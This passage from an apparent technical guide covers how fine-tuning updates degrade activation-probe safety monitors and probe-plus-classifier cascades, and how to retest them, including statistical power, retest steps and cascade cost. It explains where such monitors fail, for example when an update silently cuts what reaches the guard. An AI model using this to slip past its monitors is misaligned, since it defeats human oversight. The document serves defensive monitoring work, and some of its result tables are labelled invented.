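√(p(1 − p)/n)

If the true rate is 1%, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.01 × 0.99/1,000) = 0.0031, or 0.31 percentage points, with 1,000 prompts and 0.14 points with 5,000.

Suppose the company treats a rate as changed if the measured value is more than 1.96 standard errors from the old one. This test raises a false alarm about 5% of the time. The last two columns show how far the true rate must change for the test to detect it about 80% of the time.

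| Rate before the update | Test prompts | Standard error | Rise it can detect | Fall it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, 1% | 1,000 | 0.31 points | To 2.0% | To 0.2% |
| False positives, 1% | 5,000 | 0.14 points | To 1.4% | To 0.6% |
| True positives, 70% | 100 | 4.6 points | To 82% | To 57% |

With 1,000 benign prompts, the company would usually notice if the false-positive rate doubled, but it would notice a halving only about a quarter of the time. The monitor normally flags ten of these prompts, and the company would notice a drop only if it flagged three or fewer. If the true rate fell from 1% to 0.5%, it would still flag five on average. With 5,000 prompts, the company would almost always notice a halving. The larger set is worth having because users don't complain when a monitor fails by letting prompts through.

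The table is calculated as if the old rate were exactly 1%, but the 5,000 prompts used to set the threshold add a sampling error about as large as the test set's. The combined standard error is √(0.14² + 0.14²) = 0.20 points. The measured rate could therefore be from 0.6% to 1.4% even if the update changed nothing.

With 100 harmful prompts, the company can reliably detect only large losses. It would detect a fall from 70% to 60%, the median loss for Duan's harmfulness probes, only about three times in five. It would need about 680 prompts to detect a five-point fall four times in five. Splitting the 100 prompts into five categories of harm leaves 20 in each and a standard error of 10 points, so a separate result for each category requires many more prompts.

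Comparing the verdicts prompt by prompt makes better use of a small set. Suppose the probe catches 70 of the 100 prompts before the update and 60 after it, because it now misses 12 it used to catch and catches 2 it used to miss. If the update had no overall effect, each of the 14 changes would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would then happen only 1.3% of the time, so the loss is probably real.

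### What to run after the update

The company should test the exact version it will serve. If it plans to merge the adapter and quantise the result to 4 bits, it should do both before testing. Duan recommends spot checks even after quantisation alone. The tests assume that the update is ordinary and that nobody has tampered with the stored data.

1. Run all the stored prompts through the new model, with the template and number format it will use in production. Check that every score is a valid number.
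2. Apply the old probe and threshold to the test prompts. With only a few hundred benign prompts, use the estimated-rate check instead of counting flags.
3. Reset the threshold on the 5,000 benign prompts kept for that purpose, and repeat the test.
4. Re-fit the direction on the stored training labels, set its threshold on the same 5,000 prompts, and test again. If the training labels are gone, try realignment instead.
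5. Send each harmful test request to the new model eight times, have a judge mark the answers, and count the answered requests that the monitor misses.

The company can do step 4 every time, even if the old probe seems to work.

These are invented results for the medical adapter:

| | Before the update | Old probe, old threshold | Old probe, new threshold | Re-fitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
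| Benign test prompts flagged, of 5,000 | 52 | 96 | 51 | 49 |
| Alarming clinical questions flagged, of 500 | 40 | 75 | 44 | 42 |
| Harmful prompts caught, of 100 | 71 | 78 | 67 | 70 |

With the old threshold, the probe flags 1.9% of benign prompts, above the range of 0.6% to 1.4%, so the threshold has to change. It also catches the largest number of harmful prompts at this threshold, but only because it flags more prompts of every kind. A fair comparison requires monitors with about the same false-positive rate, and on that basis the update reduced the old probe's detections from 71 to 67.

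Suppose that this net loss of four prompts comes from seven that the probe now misses and three that it newly catches. A split at least that uneven happens by chance 34% of the time, so there is no good evidence that the probe got worse. The re-fitted probe's lead of three prompts is equally weak evidence that it is better. The company should keep the old probe, which has a record on real traffic, and use the new threshold.

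Step 5 may still stop the release. Suppose the original model answered 4 of the 100 harmful requests and the monitor missed one of those 4, while the fine-tuned model answers 30 and the monitor misses 12. The monitor is about as good as before, but many more harmful requests now get through.

Other results call for different actions:

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| False-positive rate between 0.6% and 1.4%, no clear loss of detection | Keep the probe and the threshold |
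| False-positive rate outside that range, no clear loss of detection after the reset | Keep the probe and use the new threshold |
| Clear loss of detection after the reset, re-fitted probe better | Use the re-fitted probe after testing it on long documents, other languages and known attacks |
| Clear loss of detection, re-fitted probe no better | Search other layers, then turn to a guard |
| More flags on alarming clinical questions only | Add similar questions to the benign training prompts and re-fit |
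| More answered requests that the monitor misses | Strengthen the model's refusals, lower the threshold or add a guard |

Strengthening the model's refusals requires more fine-tuning, and training on safety data can shift a probe's scores more than training on ordinary data does. If the company does this, it has to repeat all five steps.

A company that uses a guard instead of a probe can skip steps 1 to 4 if the guard reads only prompts and its traffic hasn't changed. It still needs step 5 and any further tests for guards that apply.

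### Choosing which probes to retest first

A company with dozens of probes may not be able to retest them all at once. Duan's predictor of lost AUROC can help it decide which to retest first. Besides the inputs already mentioned, the predictor uses the probe's old detection rates at false positive rates of 1% and 5%, how well the probe's scores match real probabilities, the length of its weight vector, and the spread of its scores.

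Duan compared the predictor with lookup tables of past averages in four tests, each of which left a different kind of case out of the training data. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses.

| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One monitoring task | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

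Before the experiment, Duan defined success as a lead of 0.05 in at least two of the four tests. The predictor achieved that lead in three, although only narrowly for an unseen task. Most of its accuracy comes from the simplest inputs. In Duan's comparison of inputs, the correlation was 0.67 with only the model, update, task and layer, and 0.70 with all the inputs. A company could therefore get much of the benefit by recording the results of its past updates in a spreadsheet.

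Duan describes the predictor's role as "triage, not certification". If the company has time to retest only 6 of its 20 probes tonight, it can start with the 6 that have the highest predicted losses, but it still has to test the other 14. A low predicted loss also doesn't show that the threshold still works, because the predictor estimates changes in AUROC.

The predictor also saves little work when probes share a set of benign prompts. Running each stored prompt through the new model once yields the activations at every layer, which is enough to check all the probes' thresholds. Using the predictor to order the tests mainly helps when each probe has its own labelled prompts.

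### Using a probe to screen prompts for a classifier

A company doesn't have to choose between a cheap probe and a more accurate classifier. In a cascade, the probe scores every prompt and the classifier reads only some of them. If the second stage is expensive, most of the cost depends on the share of prompts that reach it. Cunningham and colleagues calculate

total cost = cost of the first stage + f × cost of the second stage

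where f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. They ignore harmful prompts because these make up a negligible share of real traffic. With a probe that costs 0.1% of the assistant's computation, a guard that costs 100% and f = 5%, the total is 0.1% + 5% = 5.1%.

In Cunningham and colleagues' experiments, the second stage was a classifier as large as the monitored model. Using either the moving-average probe or the retrained last layer as the first stage cut computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. Some cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone, which they attribute to the two stages making different mistakes.

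Other cascades use the classifier only when the probe's score is ambiguous. McKenzie and colleagues send the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median to a second monitor, then average the two monitors' scores. Sending 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B classifier worked as well as sending all of them. The cascade performed almost as well as their strongest monitor, a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama, with a fraction of the compute.

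That rule needs adjusting for real traffic. Half of the conversations in the test sets were high-stakes, so the median score was between the two classes. If only 1% of the medical assistant's prompts are harmful, the median is in the middle of the benign scores, and the rule would send the guard mostly ordinary questions. The company should instead send the guard the highest-scoring prompts, or those near the probe's threshold.

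In Kramár and colleagues' cascade for cyberattack requests, a probe clears prompts that score below one threshold, flags those that score above a higher one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of queries to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone. They report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

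A probe's uncertainty is an imperfect reason to call the classifier, because the classifier may do no better on the same prompts. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) points out that calls waste computation when the classifier does no better, and that replacing the probe's score with the classifier's can reduce safety. Its method uses a second probe to help decide when to call the classifier. With a finite calibration sample, the method can guarantee either a limit on the share of calls or a level of safety performance.

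### How an update affects a cascade

Fine-tuning can change how many prompts a frozen first-stage probe sends to the guard, even though the guard stays the same. This table applies Shire and Kim's ratios for a 5% threshold to the example above, where the guard uses as much compute per prompt as the assistant.

| Update | Harmless prompts sent to the guard | Cost of the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 5.1% |
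| Llama-3.1-8B, base to chat | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 25.8% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.5% | 0.6% |

In the third row, the guard receives five times as many prompts as before. If the company's servers can handle only twice the usual number, users will have to wait or some prompts will go unchecked. The company should decide in advance which it prefers.

The last row looks like a saving, but it is the most worrying result. At a 1% threshold, the same update halved the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught, and the guard can't catch a prompt it never receives. The share of harmful prompts that a screening cascade catches is

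(share that the probe passes on) × (share of those that the guard flags)

If the probe forwards 90% of harmful prompts to the guard and the guard flags 80% of those, the cascade catches 72%. If an update lowers the probe's rate to 60%, the cascade catches only 48%, but a test of the guard alone would show no change. The company should therefore run its harmful test prompts through the whole cascade, and check the probe if the number of prompts reaching the guard suddenly falls.

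The effects of a model update also depend on the cascade's design. With two thresholds, an update that raises all the probe's scores pushes some benign prompts above the upper threshold, and the probe blocks them without sending them to the classifier. McKenzie and colleagues' rule makes compute use more predictable, because it always sends the same share of prompts to the classifier. However, it averages the two monitors' scores, so an update that adds 0.2 to the probe's score adds 0.1 to the final score. A guarantee based on calibration data also stops holding when the same prompts get different scores after the update.

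The company can fix these problems the same way it fixes a shifted threshold on a single probe, by running its stored benign prompts through the new model and resetting every threshold that depends on the probe. A screening threshold takes fewer prompts to reset. If it passes on 5% of harmless prompts, a sample of 1,000 gives about 50 of them, and the measured share has a standard error of only 0.7 percentage points. A first stage can also use a looser threshold than a probe that blocks users directly, because each false alarm leads only to one extra call to the guard. Passing on 10% of harmless prompts instead of 5% would raise the compute required from 5.1% to 10.1%, but the guard would also receive more of the harmful prompts whose scores have dropped.
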